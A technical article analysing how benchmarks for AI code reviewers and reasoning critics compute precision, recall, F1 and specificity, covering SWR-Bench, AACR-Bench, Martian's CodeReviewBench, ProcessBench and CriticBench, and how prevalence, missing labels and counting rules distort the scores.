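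Repeated sampling offers finer control. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) ran each query three times and took the majority verdict. A tester could also require one vote or all three. If the example reviewer from earlier sections, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, made its errors independently on each run, the results would be:

| Votes needed to flag | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
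|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 27.1% | 7.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% | 39.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.1% | 91.3% |

Real gains will be smaller, because a model that misreads a piece of code once will probably misread it again. If the model always gave the same verdict on the same code, all three rows would be identical.

A tester can also have the reviewer output a confidence score for each finding, then discard findings below a threshold. The scores do not have to be accurate probabilities, as long as correct findings tend to get higher ones. If the reviewer assigns 90% to nearly every finding, the curve will have only a few distinct points. Severity labels can serve the same purpose. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* turned the output of two rule-based scanners into scores by adding up the warnings and errors for each function, weighting the two differently.

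Two settings can be joined by a straight line on a ROC plot, but not on a precision-recall plot. A team could reach any point on the ROC line by choosing between the settings at random for each item. On a precision-recall plot at 5% prevalence, A and B have precisions of 19% and 61%, so the midpoint of a line between them is 40%. But a team that sent half of its items to each would have a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 11%, which gives a precision of only 26%. The tester should also choose a setting on one set of items and measure it on another, because the best of many settings will look better than it is on the items used to pick it.

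Even single points are useful for comparing systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) plots how many false alarms and how many real bugs each system discards from the warnings of an automated checker. There were 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. Treating a warning that the system keeps as a flag gives these rates:

| System | Bugs kept (recall) | False alarms kept (false-positive rate) |
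|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 40 of 40 (100%) | 58 of 160 (36%) |
| BugLens | 26 of 40 (65%) | 33 of 160 (21%) |
| Codex | 22 of 40 (55%) | 36 of 160 (23%) |

BugLens beats Codex on both counts, so on these figures it is the better choice at any prevalence. The choice between BugLens and EVIDENT depends on how serious it is to lose a bug. EVIDENT, which ran on GPT-5.5 here, has the model build a test harness for each warning but does not let it make the final decision. It lost none of the 40 bugs in the sample, but with so few, its true loss rate could be as high as 7%.

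## How are false alarms counted when a reviewer writes several comments?

Specificity per pull request is easy to measure, because a clean pull request either receives at least one comment or receives none. But a pull request with one false comment counts the same as one with twenty, so a tester may prefer to count comments. Specificity for comments requires a count of true negatives, which are the places where the reviewer was right to write nothing, and the tester has to decide how big a place is before counting them.

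That decision can change the result enormously. On the 500 clean pull requests in SWR-Bench, the tool PR-Review, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 649 false findings. According to the published version of the study, *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the average clean pull request changes 6.85 files and adds 112.6 lines. These are the highest false-positive rates that 649 findings could produce:

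| Unit | Units in the 500 clean pull requests | Highest false-positive rate | Lowest specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added line | 56,300 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Changed file | 3,425 | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| Pull request | 500 | 100% | 0% |

The true rates may be lower, because several findings can fall on one line, file or pull request. The figure for lines looks best only because there are so many lines. Counting by line also doesn't suit some findings, because, as Zeng and colleagues note, a requested change may concern the architecture and span many parts of the code.

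A reviewer can put three complaints into one comment or spread one complaint over three comments, so Zeng and colleagues have a language model split each review into distinct findings before counting. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial review tools, does the same.

Even then, testers differ on how to count duplicates. Suppose a reviewer writes three comments on code with one known bug. Two describe the bug and the third is wrong.

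- Zeng and colleagues count each known issue that the reviewer found as a true positive and each finding that matches nothing as a false one. That makes one of each, a precision of 50%.
- In the first version of CR-Bench, Pereira and colleagues classified every comment separately, which makes two hits out of three, or 67%.
- *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of reviews of 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors, credits each error only once and counts unmatched findings as false. The second report of the bug would then be a false positive, and precision would be 33%.

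### False comments per clean item

A tester can avoid counting true negatives by reporting the average number of false comments per clean item, which was 1.30 for PR-Review. Unlike a proportion, this average can be greater than 1.

If false comments occur independently and at a constant average rate, the average number per clean pull request gives a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, the share of clean pull requests with at least one false comment. An average of 1.30 would give a share of 1 − e<sup>−1.30</sup>, or 73%. The average alone does not determine the share, so a careful tester would report both.

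A paper that reports comments per item should also state what the item is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, tested five models on 200 pull requests and give the number of comments per patch, which is only a part of a pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent that could explore the code, wrote 0.089 comments per patch, which seems like very few. But its recall and precision imply about 380 comments in all, or 1.9 per pull request, if each issue it found accounts for one correct comment. GPT-5.2, when a search tool supplied it with related code, wrote 2.47 comments per patch, which by the same calculation is about 53 per pull request. Every pull request in AACR-Bench has known issues, so neither figure shows how many comments the models would write on clean ones.

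### From comments per item to precision

The precision formula from earlier sections assumes one verdict per item. For a reviewer that writes several comments, let h be the average number of correct findings per defective item and λ the average number of false comments per item. Among N items, πN are defective, so the reviewer makes πhN correct findings and λN false comments. N cancels, which leaves

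precision = πh / (πh + λ)

In odds form this is

precision / (1 − precision) = π × h / λ

The ratio h/λ replaces the likelihood ratio r/f used for single verdicts. Unlike with single verdicts, precision stays below 100% even when every item is defective, because a reviewer can also make false comments on a defective item.

To apply the formula to PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro, we need its h and λ. It found 23.18% of the known issues, and pull requests that needed changes had 1.90 known issues on average, so h is 0.2318 × 1.90, or about 0.44. Over all 1,000 pull requests it made 1.10 false findings per pull request. With half of them defective,

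precision = 0.5 × 0.44 / (0.5 × 0.44 + 1.10) = 16.7%

which matches the published 16.65%. If only 10% of pull requests needed changes, precision would be 0.044 / (0.044 + 1.10), or 3.8%.

This calculation assumes that λ is the same on clean and defective items. In SWR-Bench it was not: PR-Review made about 0.90 false findings per pull request that needed changes and 1.30 per clean one. Separate values for the two groups give

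precision = πh / (πh + πλ<sub>defective</sub> + (1 − π)λ<sub>clean</sub>)

| Share of pull requests that need changes | Precision with one λ | Precision with separate λs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

At a 10% share, a developer would read about 30 findings to get one that matched a needed change. The correction is small here, but it could be large for a reviewer that writes long reviews of faulty code and seldom comments on sound code. The simple formula would make such a reviewer look much worse than it is.

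To reach 50% precision at a 10% share, with h still at 0.44, PR-Review could make at most 0.044 false findings per pull request. That is one false finding in every 23 pull requests, a 25-fold reduction.

GPT-5, running in the same tool, had a slightly higher F1 on the benchmark than Gemini. It made 0.68 correct findings per defective pull request, but about 1.98 false findings per pull request. The ratio of these two rates, h/λ, is 0.34, compared with 0.40 for Gemini, so the simple formula gives GPT-5 a lower precision at any share of defective pull requests.

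SWR-Bench suggests that multiplying a tool's published recall by the number of issues in a new project's defective pull requests would give a poor estimate of h. PR-Review's recall fell from 38% on pull requests with one known issue to 12% on those with four, while h, the average number of known issues it found per defective pull request, rose only from 0.38 to 0.47.

### When the list of known defects is incomplete

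The formula takes the labels at face value. If a reviewer reports a real defect that is not on the tester's list, the tester scores the report as false. Suppose that of ten comments, three match the list, three describe real but unlisted defects and four are wrong. True precision is 60%, but measured precision is 30%. In general,

measured precision = true precision × share of correct comments that match the list

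Missing labels distort precision more when defects are rare, because more of the comments then fall on supposedly clean items, where every comment counts as false. Suppose one in ten of PR-Review's "false" findings was right. Its precision would rise from 17% to 25% on SWR-Bench's balanced mix, and from 3.4% to 13%, nearly four times as high, if only 10% of pull requests had defects. (Some of the "clean" pull requests would then not be clean.) A very low precision calculated for ordinary work may therefore be largely due to a small number of missing labels.

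Lists of defects have gaps. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues ran 20 review tools on a test set of 50 pull requests with 136 listed issues. They grouped similar comments that matched nothing on the list and found 41 concerns that at least three unrelated tools had raised. Many of the concerns they inspected by hand were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools reported. Others were minor points that the annotators may have left out on purpose. Agreement between tools does not prove that a concern is valid, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

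The list also contained doubtful entries. All 20 tools missed six of the issues, four of which were minor points of style. At least three other entries were wrong or debatable, including an objection to code that the original programmer had confirmed was intentional. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues conclude that an incomplete list understates precision and overstates recall, but the claim about recall does not always hold. Leaving out issues that the reviewer found reduces both the number of known issues and the number counted as caught. Recall is overstated only if the reviewer is worse at finding the unlisted issues than the listed ones, but several tools raised each of the 41 concerns.

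Some researchers respond by not reporting precision. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) measures only how many known findings a reviewer recovers, on the ground that counting unmatched comments as false would be misleading. This avoids a biased figure but leaves the number of false alarms unknown.

Another option is to ask experts to judge each comment. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues did this for 150 comments from 11 tools. The experts rated 24.0% of the comments accurate, 53.3% partly accurate and 22.7% inaccurate. They had seen the whole pull request, including later commits, and marked many comments down because a later commit had fixed the problem. Counting those comments as correct raised the accurate share to 60.7%. Counting every partly accurate comment as correct would have raised it to 77.3%. Precision on the same ratings could therefore range from 24% to 77%, depending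 on how partly accurate comments are counted.

Experts also disagree with one another. Three developers classified 60 of GPT-5.2's comments for the second version of CR-Bench, and Pereira and colleagues found that agreement between any two of them was only 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Outside experts know less about a project than its programmers do, and OpenAI found with CriticGPT that people can come to believe an invented problem is real when a critique sounds confident.

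Running the code removes some of this subjectivity, but it may not settle whether a finding is a false alarm. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a reviewer flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed all their hidden tests. The researchers had a model extract the inputs mentioned in each finding, then ran the program and a reference solution on them. The results differed for two findings and matched for nine, and the other nine findings yielded no valid input. Neither a difference nor a match was conclusive, because a program can differ from the reference without violating its specification, and a finding can be right even if the program and the reference agree on the input it mentions.

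CR-Bench puts valid suggestions in a separate category so that correct reports of unlisted defects do not count as noise, but this makes the score depend on the judge. In the second version, three judges rated identical comments from nine systems. GPT-5.4 gave every system its highest usefulness rate, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave every system its lowest. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems only under the same judge. The category also lets a reviewer raise its usefulness rate by adding safe, minor suggestions.

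A tester can instead add to the list of known defects. Qodo, which sells a review tool, plants defects in pull requests and says it adds any natural ones found in a final check. *When Does a Second Model Help?* lists only the planted errors, so it counts a correct report of a defect that was already in the code as a false positive.

AACR-Bench took this approach furthest. Its list began with 391 issues from human reviews. Zhang, Yu and colleagues then had six models review the same pull requests and asked 80 software engineers to check the models' comments. At least two engineers checked each comment. This added 1,114 issues, for a total of 1,505.

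All five models tested were among the six that had supplied comments. The list is therefore more likely to include the kinds of issue these models notice, and a model added later could lose points for finding a real issue that isn't on it. The longer list may also be incomplete. The engineers checked 2,145 model comments, but GPT-5.2 alone wrote about 10,600 in one test configuration, of which only 6.7% counted as correct. Most of the rest may be wrong, but probably no one has checked more than a fraction of them.

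### Averaging over pull requests or pooling the comments

After deciding which comments are correct, a tester must still combine the results into one precision figure. Pooling divides the number of correct comments by the total number of comments, so pull requests with more comments count for more. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues instead calculate precision for each pull request and average the results, which gives a pull request with one comment the same weight as one with twenty.

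When a reviewer makes no comments on a pull request, its precision is zero divided by zero, so averaging precision across pull requests requires a rule for these cases. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) evaluates the review bot that OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, uses on its own code. It treats a comment as correct if the programmer adopted it, and counts pull requests without suggestions as perfectly precise, since sometimes approval is all that is needed.

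Suppose a reviewer handles ten pull requests. It writes ten comments on the first, of which two are right, and two comments on the second, of which one is right. It makes no comments on the other eight.

| Method | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all comments | 3 / 12 | 25% |
| Average over pull requests with comments | (20% + 50%) / 2 | 35% |
| Average over all pull requests, with silence as 100% | (20% + 50% + 8 × 100%) / 10 | 87% |

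Three-quarters of this reviewer's comments are wrong, but it scores 87% under the OpenHands rule. It would get the same score if all eight other pull requests had serious bugs that it missed, and a reviewer that never commented would get 100%.

The rule also hides the effect of rare defects. If a reviewer writes at most one comment per item, its score under the rule is 1 − f(1 − π), or one minus the share of all items that receive a false alarm. The example reviewer from earlier sections, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, scores 95.0% when half the items are defective and 90.2% when 2% are. Its pooled precision falls from 88.9% to 14.0% between the same two cases. When defects are rare, the score is close to specificity, which is useful to know, but a reader who sees it labelled "precision" will expect about nine comments in ten to be right.

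Wang and Smith report that their bot's precision is approaching that of human reviewers. If the rule applies to both, that comparison depends partly on how often each had nothing to suggest. A reader who knows the share of pull requests without suggestions, s, can undo the rule:

average precision where there were comments = (reported score − s) / (1 − s)

In the example this is (87% − 80%) / 20%, or 35%.

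F1 depends on the order of calculation too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* calculates precision, recall and F1 for each review session and then averages them, so its reported F1 is not the harmonic mean of its reported precision and recall. For example, if one session has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 33%, so the average F1 is 33%. But average precision and average recall are both 60%, from which a reader would calculate an F1 of 60%.

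Pooled precision can also reward silence, though less directly. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) notes that a review pipeline can raise its precision by deleting comments that are likely to be wrong, and that the figure does not show how many of the deleted comments were right. In one of its tests, keeping only findings on which models from different families agreed lowered the error rate but cut the yield from eight to six. The paper recommends reporting the error rate of the deletions alongside precision. This extra figure matters even more under the OpenHands rule, because deleting the only comment on a pull request can never lower the score. Deleting a wrong comment raises that pull request's precision from 0% to 100%, and deleting a correct one leaves it at 100% even though the reviewer no longer reports the defect.

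## Which metrics do code-review benchmarks report?

*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found 457 code-review metrics in 112 studies. The 99 papers it surveys, from 2015 to 2025, also show a change in the tasks being tested. Researchers built 14 datasets for understanding a code change before large language models, but only one since. Nearly 60% of the newer datasets are for peer review, in which a system examines a change and comments on it.

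A written comment can be scored by its text similarity to a human reviewer's comment. BLEU, for example, counts the words and phrases the two share. But "the loop skips the last element" and "off-by-one error in the range" describe the same bug and share almost no words, while "this can be null" and "this can't be null" are nearly identical and contradict each other. According to Khan and colleagues, a review of code-generation research found that similarity measures correlated only weakly with whether the code was correct. The newer benchmarks described here test whether a comment identifies a known problem, whatever its wording.

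*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns 234 human review comments on 184 pull requests into executable tests instead of comparing texts. A coding agent revises the code using an AI reviewer's comments, and the score is the share of tests that pass. This is a kind of recall, because the benchmark does not evaluate the reviewer's other comments. Fewer than one in five of the original 1,313 human comments remained after filtering and conversion, so the set probably favours problems that a test can detect.

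*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents MCR-Bench, a benchmark that follows defects through several rounds of review. Its 2,269 review tasks come from merged pull requests whose authors had revised the code in response to reviewers. A language model listed the defects that reviewers had raised and marked each as new, open, resolved or reopened after every round. The researchers kept a task only if three such runs agreed, and six developers then checked the labels. Unlike a single-round test, MCR-Bench can detect when a model reports a defect that the author has already fixed. Zheng and colleagues found that models confused old, resolved and new defects, and that they performed worse as the number of rounds grew.

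### Greptile's 50 bugs and the lists built on them

Several commercial benchmarks share the same pull requests. Greptile built its *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)* from ten bug fixes in each of five open-source projects. It traced each bug to the change that introduced it and resubmitted that change as a new pull request. Greptile counted a bug as caught if the tool commented on the faulty code and explained the effect. Greptile states that false alarms did not affect the score.

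Utture (2025), in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, extended this set for Augment, another company that sells a review tool. Many of the pull requests contained real problems that were missing from Greptile's list. Augment added these by hand, checked them against the tools' output, and calculated precision and recall on the longer list. Four of the tools took part in both tests:

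| Tool | Catch rate, Greptile's test (July 2025) | Recall, Augment's test (December 2025) | Precision, Augment's test | F1, Augment's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 82% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Cursor | 58% | 41% | 60% | 49% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| CodeRabbit | 44% | 43% | 36% | 39% |

In the first test, Greptile caught nearly twice as many bugs as CodeRabbit, but in the second their recall was almost the same. The longer list is one likely reason. The tools had also had five months of updates, and a different vendor judged the second test.

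Martian, a company independent of the tools it ranks, revised the list again for the offline part of CodeReviewBench. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues removed a wrong label, added severity ratings and tested more tools. The paper discloses that two of its authors work for Greptile and Augment. The paper counts 136 issues, but Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks*, a guide to the public tests, gives 173, so scores from different dates may be based on different lists. Qodo also warns that results from the three tests are not independent replications, because they all use the same 50 pull requests.

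Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes a benchmark of 580 issues injected into 100 merged pull requests that nobody had reverted or quickly repaired. A language model first injected breaches of each project's coding rules, then added one to three functional bugs per pull request. At most 300 of the issues are functional bugs, so a tool that caught every bug but ignored coding rules could miss nearly half the issues or more. A comment counts as a hit only if it describes the issue correctly and points to the right place.

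### What the benchmarks contain and report

SWR-Bench, CR-Bench and AACR-Bench, from earlier sections, are included for comparison.

| Benchmark | Clean items | Source of the defects | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | None of 50 | Past bugs, traced back from their fixes | Known bug |
| Augment | None of 50 | Greptile's bugs and issues added by hand | Comment and listed issue |
| Martian, offline | None of 50 | A revision of Augment's list | Comment and listed issue |
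| Martian, online | Not labelled | Whatever developers fixed after the review | Suggestion and developer's fix |
| Qodo | None of 100 | Injected bugs and rule breaches | Comment and listed issue |
| SWR-Bench | 500 of 1,000 | Changes that human reviewers requested | Finding and requested change |
| CR-Bench | None of 174 | Past bugs, traced back from their fixes | Comment and known bug |
| AACR-Bench | None of 200 | Human reviews and checked model comments | Comment and listed issue |
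| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | None of 184 | Human review comments | Test |
| MCR-Bench | None, though a later round may have no open defects | Defects that human reviewers raised | Defect in each round |

The commercial benchmarks and Martian's publish these measures:

| Benchmark | Recall | Precision | F1 or F-beta | Specificity | Precision-recall curve | Expected prevalence in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
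| Greptile | Yes, as "catch rate" | No | No | No | No | No |
| Augment | Yes | Yes | F1 | No | One point per tool | No |
| Qodo | Yes | Yes | F1 | No | Two settings for its own tool | No |
| Martian, offline | Yes | Yes | F1 and F-beta | No | One point per tool | No |
| Martian, online | Yes, in a special sense | Yes, in a special sense | F1 and F-beta | No | One point per tool | No |

Greptile, Augment, Qodo and the offline part of Martian cannot measure specificity per pull request because they contain no clean pull requests. SWR-Bench contains some but reports no false-positive rate. Wynter reports results on clean pull requests separately, but it has only five.

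Zhang and colleagues plot 15 tools and describe a frontier on which tools that comment more find more problems but are wrong more often. Because each point is a different tool, the plot is not a precision-recall curve in the usual sense. A buyer can see from it what other products achieve, but not what would happen if she made one product stricter.

### What "precision" means in Martian's two parts

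Martian uses the same words for different quantities offline and online:

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the tool's comments that match an issue on the experts' list | Share of the tool's suggestions that match something the developer fixed afterwards |
| Recall | Share of the listed issues that the tool found | Share of the issues fixed after the review that the tool had suggested |

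For the online part, GPT-5 Nano lists the tool's suggestions on each merged pull request, lists the problems the developer fixed after the review, and matches the two lists. A suggestion that caught part of a problem counts as correct.

Suppose a tool makes five comments. Four correctly point out a serious bug, a typo, an unclear name and a timing fault, and the fifth is wrong. The developer fixes the first three problems and leaves the timing fault for a later pull request. Online precision is three out of five, or 60%. If the experts had listed only the serious bug and the timing fault, offline precision would be two out of five, or 40%. Both figures are lower than the share of comments that are correct, which is four out of five, or 80%. CodeRabbit explains its online precision of 49.2% as roughly one comment in two leading to a code change, which is close to what the figure measures.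 The comments that led to no change may still be correct.

Online recall is further from its usual meaning. Its denominator contains only the problems that someone fixed after the review, so a bug that both the tool and the developer missed does not count. The tool also influences the denominator, because developers fix things that it suggests. If the developer fixes everything the tool pointed out and nothing else, recall is 100%, however many bugs remain. Martian also collects only pull requests on which a tool has commented, so the data exclude any defective pull request that a tool passed without comment.

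The online and offline parts still rank tools somewhat similarly on precision. Across 11 tools, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 for precision (95% interval 0.12 to 0.94), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.53 for recall, which was not statistically significant, and −0.05 for F1. They expected F1 to transfer badly. Precision averages about one and a half times recall online, because developers fix selectively, but is lower than recall offline, so F1 is limited mainly by recall online and by precision offline.

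### Most vendors win their own tests

Greptile, Augment and Qodo each came first in their own test. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, describes this as the usual pattern and admits that DeepSource, which published the article, also has its own benchmark. Greptile called its test "independent" in August 2025 but later removed the word. Entelligence's *Evaluation Benchmark* is unusually open about its bias, stating that when a match was ambiguous, Entelligence gave its own tool the benefit of the doubt and judged the others strictly.

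A vendor can gain an advantage on its own benchmark without cheating, because it decides what counts as a defect and has probably built its product around the same definition. Qodo's product, for example, checks code against a project's own standards, and its benchmark includes many breaches of such standards.

Martian's independence partly solves this problem, but vendors can still choose which of its results to advertise. CodeRabbit claimed first place for online F1 in January and February 2026, and Baz claimed first place for precision in late February. Cubic led on online F1 from 21 March to 20 April, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review* (Butler, 2026) reports Greptile in first place on 30 July. *How we built high quality AI code review agent*, from Augment Code, ranks Augment first offline with an F1 of 53.8%. These claims may all be true.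 The tools also change quickly, and Zhang and colleagues detected eight abrupt shifts in the daily F1 of six tools within about nine weeks.

### Is F1 a good way to rank tools?

Utture calls the F-score the best measure of review quality but gives little argument for it. Zhang and colleagues make F1 their default for two reasons. It balances precision, which on its own favors tools that comment very little, against recall, which on its own favors tools that comment a lot. They also think F1 is harder to manipulate, because a tool that improves precision or recall often lowers the other.

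The first reason is sound. On Martian's offline set, Graphite had 75% precision, the highest of any tool in Augment's comparison, but it found only 12 of 137 bugs, so its F1 is about 16%. Few teams would want it as their only reviewer.

The second reason is weaker, because F1 can reward comments that are probably wrong. With pooled counts, F1 is twice the number of correct comments divided by the number of comments plus the number of known issues. Suppose a tool posts one more comment, which has a probability p of being right and finding a new issue. The numerator rises by 2p on average, and the denominator rises by 1. F1 therefore increases, on average, whenever

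p > F1 / 2

A tool with an F1 of 50% can expect to raise its score by posting any comment with more than a 25% chance of being right. At an F1 of 20%, close to the best scores on SWR-Bench, the threshold falls to 10%, or nine false alarms for each correct finding. For F-beta, the threshold is F<sub>β</sub> / (1 + β²). At a score of 50%, this is 40% for F0.5 and 10% for F2. The measures therefore give false alarms different weights, none of which is based on how long a developer takes to deal with one.

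The choice of β can also decide the ranking. These are results from Martian's online part in March and April 2026, for four of 11 tools:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Rank by F0.5 | Rank by F1 | Rank by F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greptile | 72.8% | 37.4% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Copilot | 60.9% | 33.8% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

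Cubic beats Greptile and Copilot on both precision and recall, so it ranks above them at any β. Greptile and CodeRabbit swap ranks as β changes because each is better on one of the two. Martian lets readers adjust β on its website, which is more useful than a fixed F1 if they know how they want to weigh precision against recall. Baz favours precision and F0.5, arguing that teams ignore a noisy reviewer. But Qodo points out that the head of security at a financial company might disregard the overall winner and look only at missed authorisation and data-exposure bugs.

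Qodo also argues for valuing recall because a vendor can raise precision later by filtering out doubtful comments, whereas recall depends on how well the system understands the code. But filtering usually removes some correct comments too, so a team may get lower recall than Qodo measures before filtering.

F1 is therefore acceptable for a first comparison of tools on the same pull requests, if precision and recall are reported with it. The ranking may not hold on other pull requests, since F1 also changes with prevalence and the two parts of Martian's benchmark rank tools completely differently.

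### Can F1 predict how much work a tool will cause?

F1 is much less useful for predicting workload. In Augment's test, Codex had an F1 of 41% and CodeRabbit 39%. Assuming one correct comment per issue found, their results per 100 known issues would be:

| Tool | Issues found | False comments | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 29 | 14 | 41% |
| CodeRabbit | 43 | 76 | 39% |

CodeRabbit would find about 50% more issues, but its users would read more than five times as many false comments. The F1 scores are nearly equal, so they don't reflect either difference.

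Raw counts are more helpful. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports the number of true and false positives from running two Anthropic models on Martian's offline set. Haiku 4.5 found 56 issues and made 116 false comments, while Sonnet 4.6 found 30 and made 55. Haiku has the higher F1, 36.4% against 27.1%, but it made 2.3 false comments per pull request and Sonnet made 1.1. On these figures, a team that chose Haiku would get 26 more issues and 61 more false comments. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) likewise publishes how many comments each system generated and how many matched a known issue.

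Even raw counts describe only defective pull requests when the test set has no others. Augment Code reports that its tool made 3.6 comments per pull request on Martian's offline set, with a precision of 47.0% and a recall of 62.8%. That is about 1.7 correct comments and 1.9 false ones each time. Suppose that in ordinary work 10% of pull requests have issues of this kind and that the tool keeps these rates on them. Its precision then depends on how many false comments it makes on the other 90%:

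| False comments per clean pull request | Correct comments per 100 pull requests | False comments per 100 pull requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 19 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 64 | 21% |
| 1.9 | 17 | 190 | 8% |

The benchmark is consistent with every row, though true precision could be higher in each row if the list of issues is incomplete. A team deciding whether its developers will tolerate the tool needs to know which row applies, and it could not work that out from a higher or lower F1 on the same 50 pull requests.

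Before injecting any defects, Qodo had 100 merged pull requests that it had selected for being clean and checked against each project's rules. If it ran every tool on these originals as well as on the altered versions, it could report the number of false comments per clean pull request and the share of clean pull requests that received any. A few originals would turn out to contain real bugs, which Qodo could look for by having people check the comments.

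## Which metrics do benchmarks for critiques of reasoning and research papers report?

Benchmarks for reasoning usually include clean items, which most code-review benchmarks lack. A mathematics problem has a known answer, so a tester can start from solutions that reach it. Nobody can certify that a research paper is free of errors, and the same is true of a pull request.

### ProcessBench and its "F1"

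In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model under test must name the first wrong step in a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem, or declare the whole solution correct. Twelve open-weight models wrote the 3,400 solutions, to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level. Steps after the first error don't count, because they may follow correctly from a wrong number, which makes it debatable whether they are wrong too.

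Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed. The remaining labels are reliable, but the discarded solutions probably include many that an AI reviewer would also find hard.

The researchers began with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. The experts then found mistakes in the reasoning behind 3.5% of the right answers in GSM8K, the easiest set of problems, and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, the hardest. As a result, only 1,179 of the solutions (34.7%) are correct. A test set that treated every solution with a right final answer as error-free would mislabel many solutions to hard problems.

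The main score combines two accuracies. Let e be the share of erroneous solutions in which the model names the right step, and s the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Then

ProcessBench F1 = 2es / (e + s)

This score is the harmonic mean of s and e, while the usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here s is specificity, and e is a strict version of recall, because a model that rejects a faulty solution but points to the wrong step gets no credit. Specificity uses only the correct solutions and e uses only the faulty ones, so adding more correct solutions of the same kind would not change the score.

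The table compares two models from Alibaba on the 1,000 OlympiadBench solutions in the test set, 661 of which contain errors. The usual F1 is calculated from e and s, without counting any rejection that points to the wrong step.

| | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong step found (e) | 61.4% | 38.7% |
| Correct solutions accepted (s) | 54.6% | 92.6% |
| ProcessBench F1, any mix | 57.8% | 54.6% |
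| Usual F1, 66% erroneous | 66.5% | 54.3% |
| Usual F1, 10% erroneous | 21.5% | 37.7% |
| Usual F1, 2% erroneous | 5.1% | 15.4% |

QwQ has a slightly higher ProcessBench score than Qwen2.5-72B, whatever the share of faulty solutions. Its usual F1 is higher when most solutions are faulty but far lower when few are, because it rejects 45.4% of correct solutions. A rejection from Qwen2.5-72B is also stronger evidence of an error. Its likelihood ratio is at least 5.2 (38.7/7.4), whereas QwQ's could not exceed 2.2 (100/45.4) even if QwQ rejected every faulty solution. The ProcessBench score, like Youden's index, can therefore rank the less useful reviewer first.

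The ProcessBench score is better than the usual F1 at exposing a model that rejects every solution. Such a model scores zero because s is zero, while its usual F1 on the OlympiadBench solutions could be 80%. But opposite faults can produce similar scores. Llama-3-8B accepted only 2.7% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and scored 4.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted 99.1% of them but found the first error in only 2.1% of the faulty ones, and scored 4.1%. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues publish e and s for every model, so readers can see which fault a model has.

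OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest in December 2024, averaging 87.9% over the four sets of problems, compared with 71.5% for QwQ and 61.9% for GPT-4o. On OlympiadBench, o1-mini found 80.2% of the first errors and accepted 95.6% of correct solutions. If 2% of solutions were erroneous, its precision at these rates would be between 27% and 32%, depending on how many faulty solutions it rejected for the wrong reason. All of these models now have successors, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports the score under the same name.

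The breakdown also shows how much repeated sampling can help. In a single run, QwQ found 37.8% of the first errors on OlympiadBench and accepted 31.9% of the correct solutions. Taking the most common verdict from eight runs raised these figures to 61.4% and 54.6%. Qwen2.5-72B gained only about five percentage points on the first measure and four on the second, which suggests that it repeated the same mistakes across runs more often than QwQ did.

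### CriticBench and the usual F1

Two benchmarks are called CriticBench. One comes from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023). The other, from *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), contains about 3,800 answers, 48.4% of them correct, to questions in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, coding and algorithms. A model judges whether each answer is right, and its score is the standard F1, with wrong answers as the positive class.

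F1 depends on the balance of classes, although Lin and colleagues chose it partly to deal with class imbalance. They compare each model with random guessing, which scores 50.8%. A program that labeled every answer incorrect would score 68.1%. Of the 15 general models in the main comparison, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat that figure, and GPT-3.5 did so with only one of its three prompts. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 67.6%, which Lin and colleagues list as an improvement of nearly 17 points over random guessing.

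GPT-4's best result, 86.0%, came from a prompt that included worked examples. That result could come from a recall of 75.5% with no false positives, or from a recall of 100% with a false-positive rate of 35%. If only 2% of answers were wrong, precision would be 100% in the first case and about 6% in the second.

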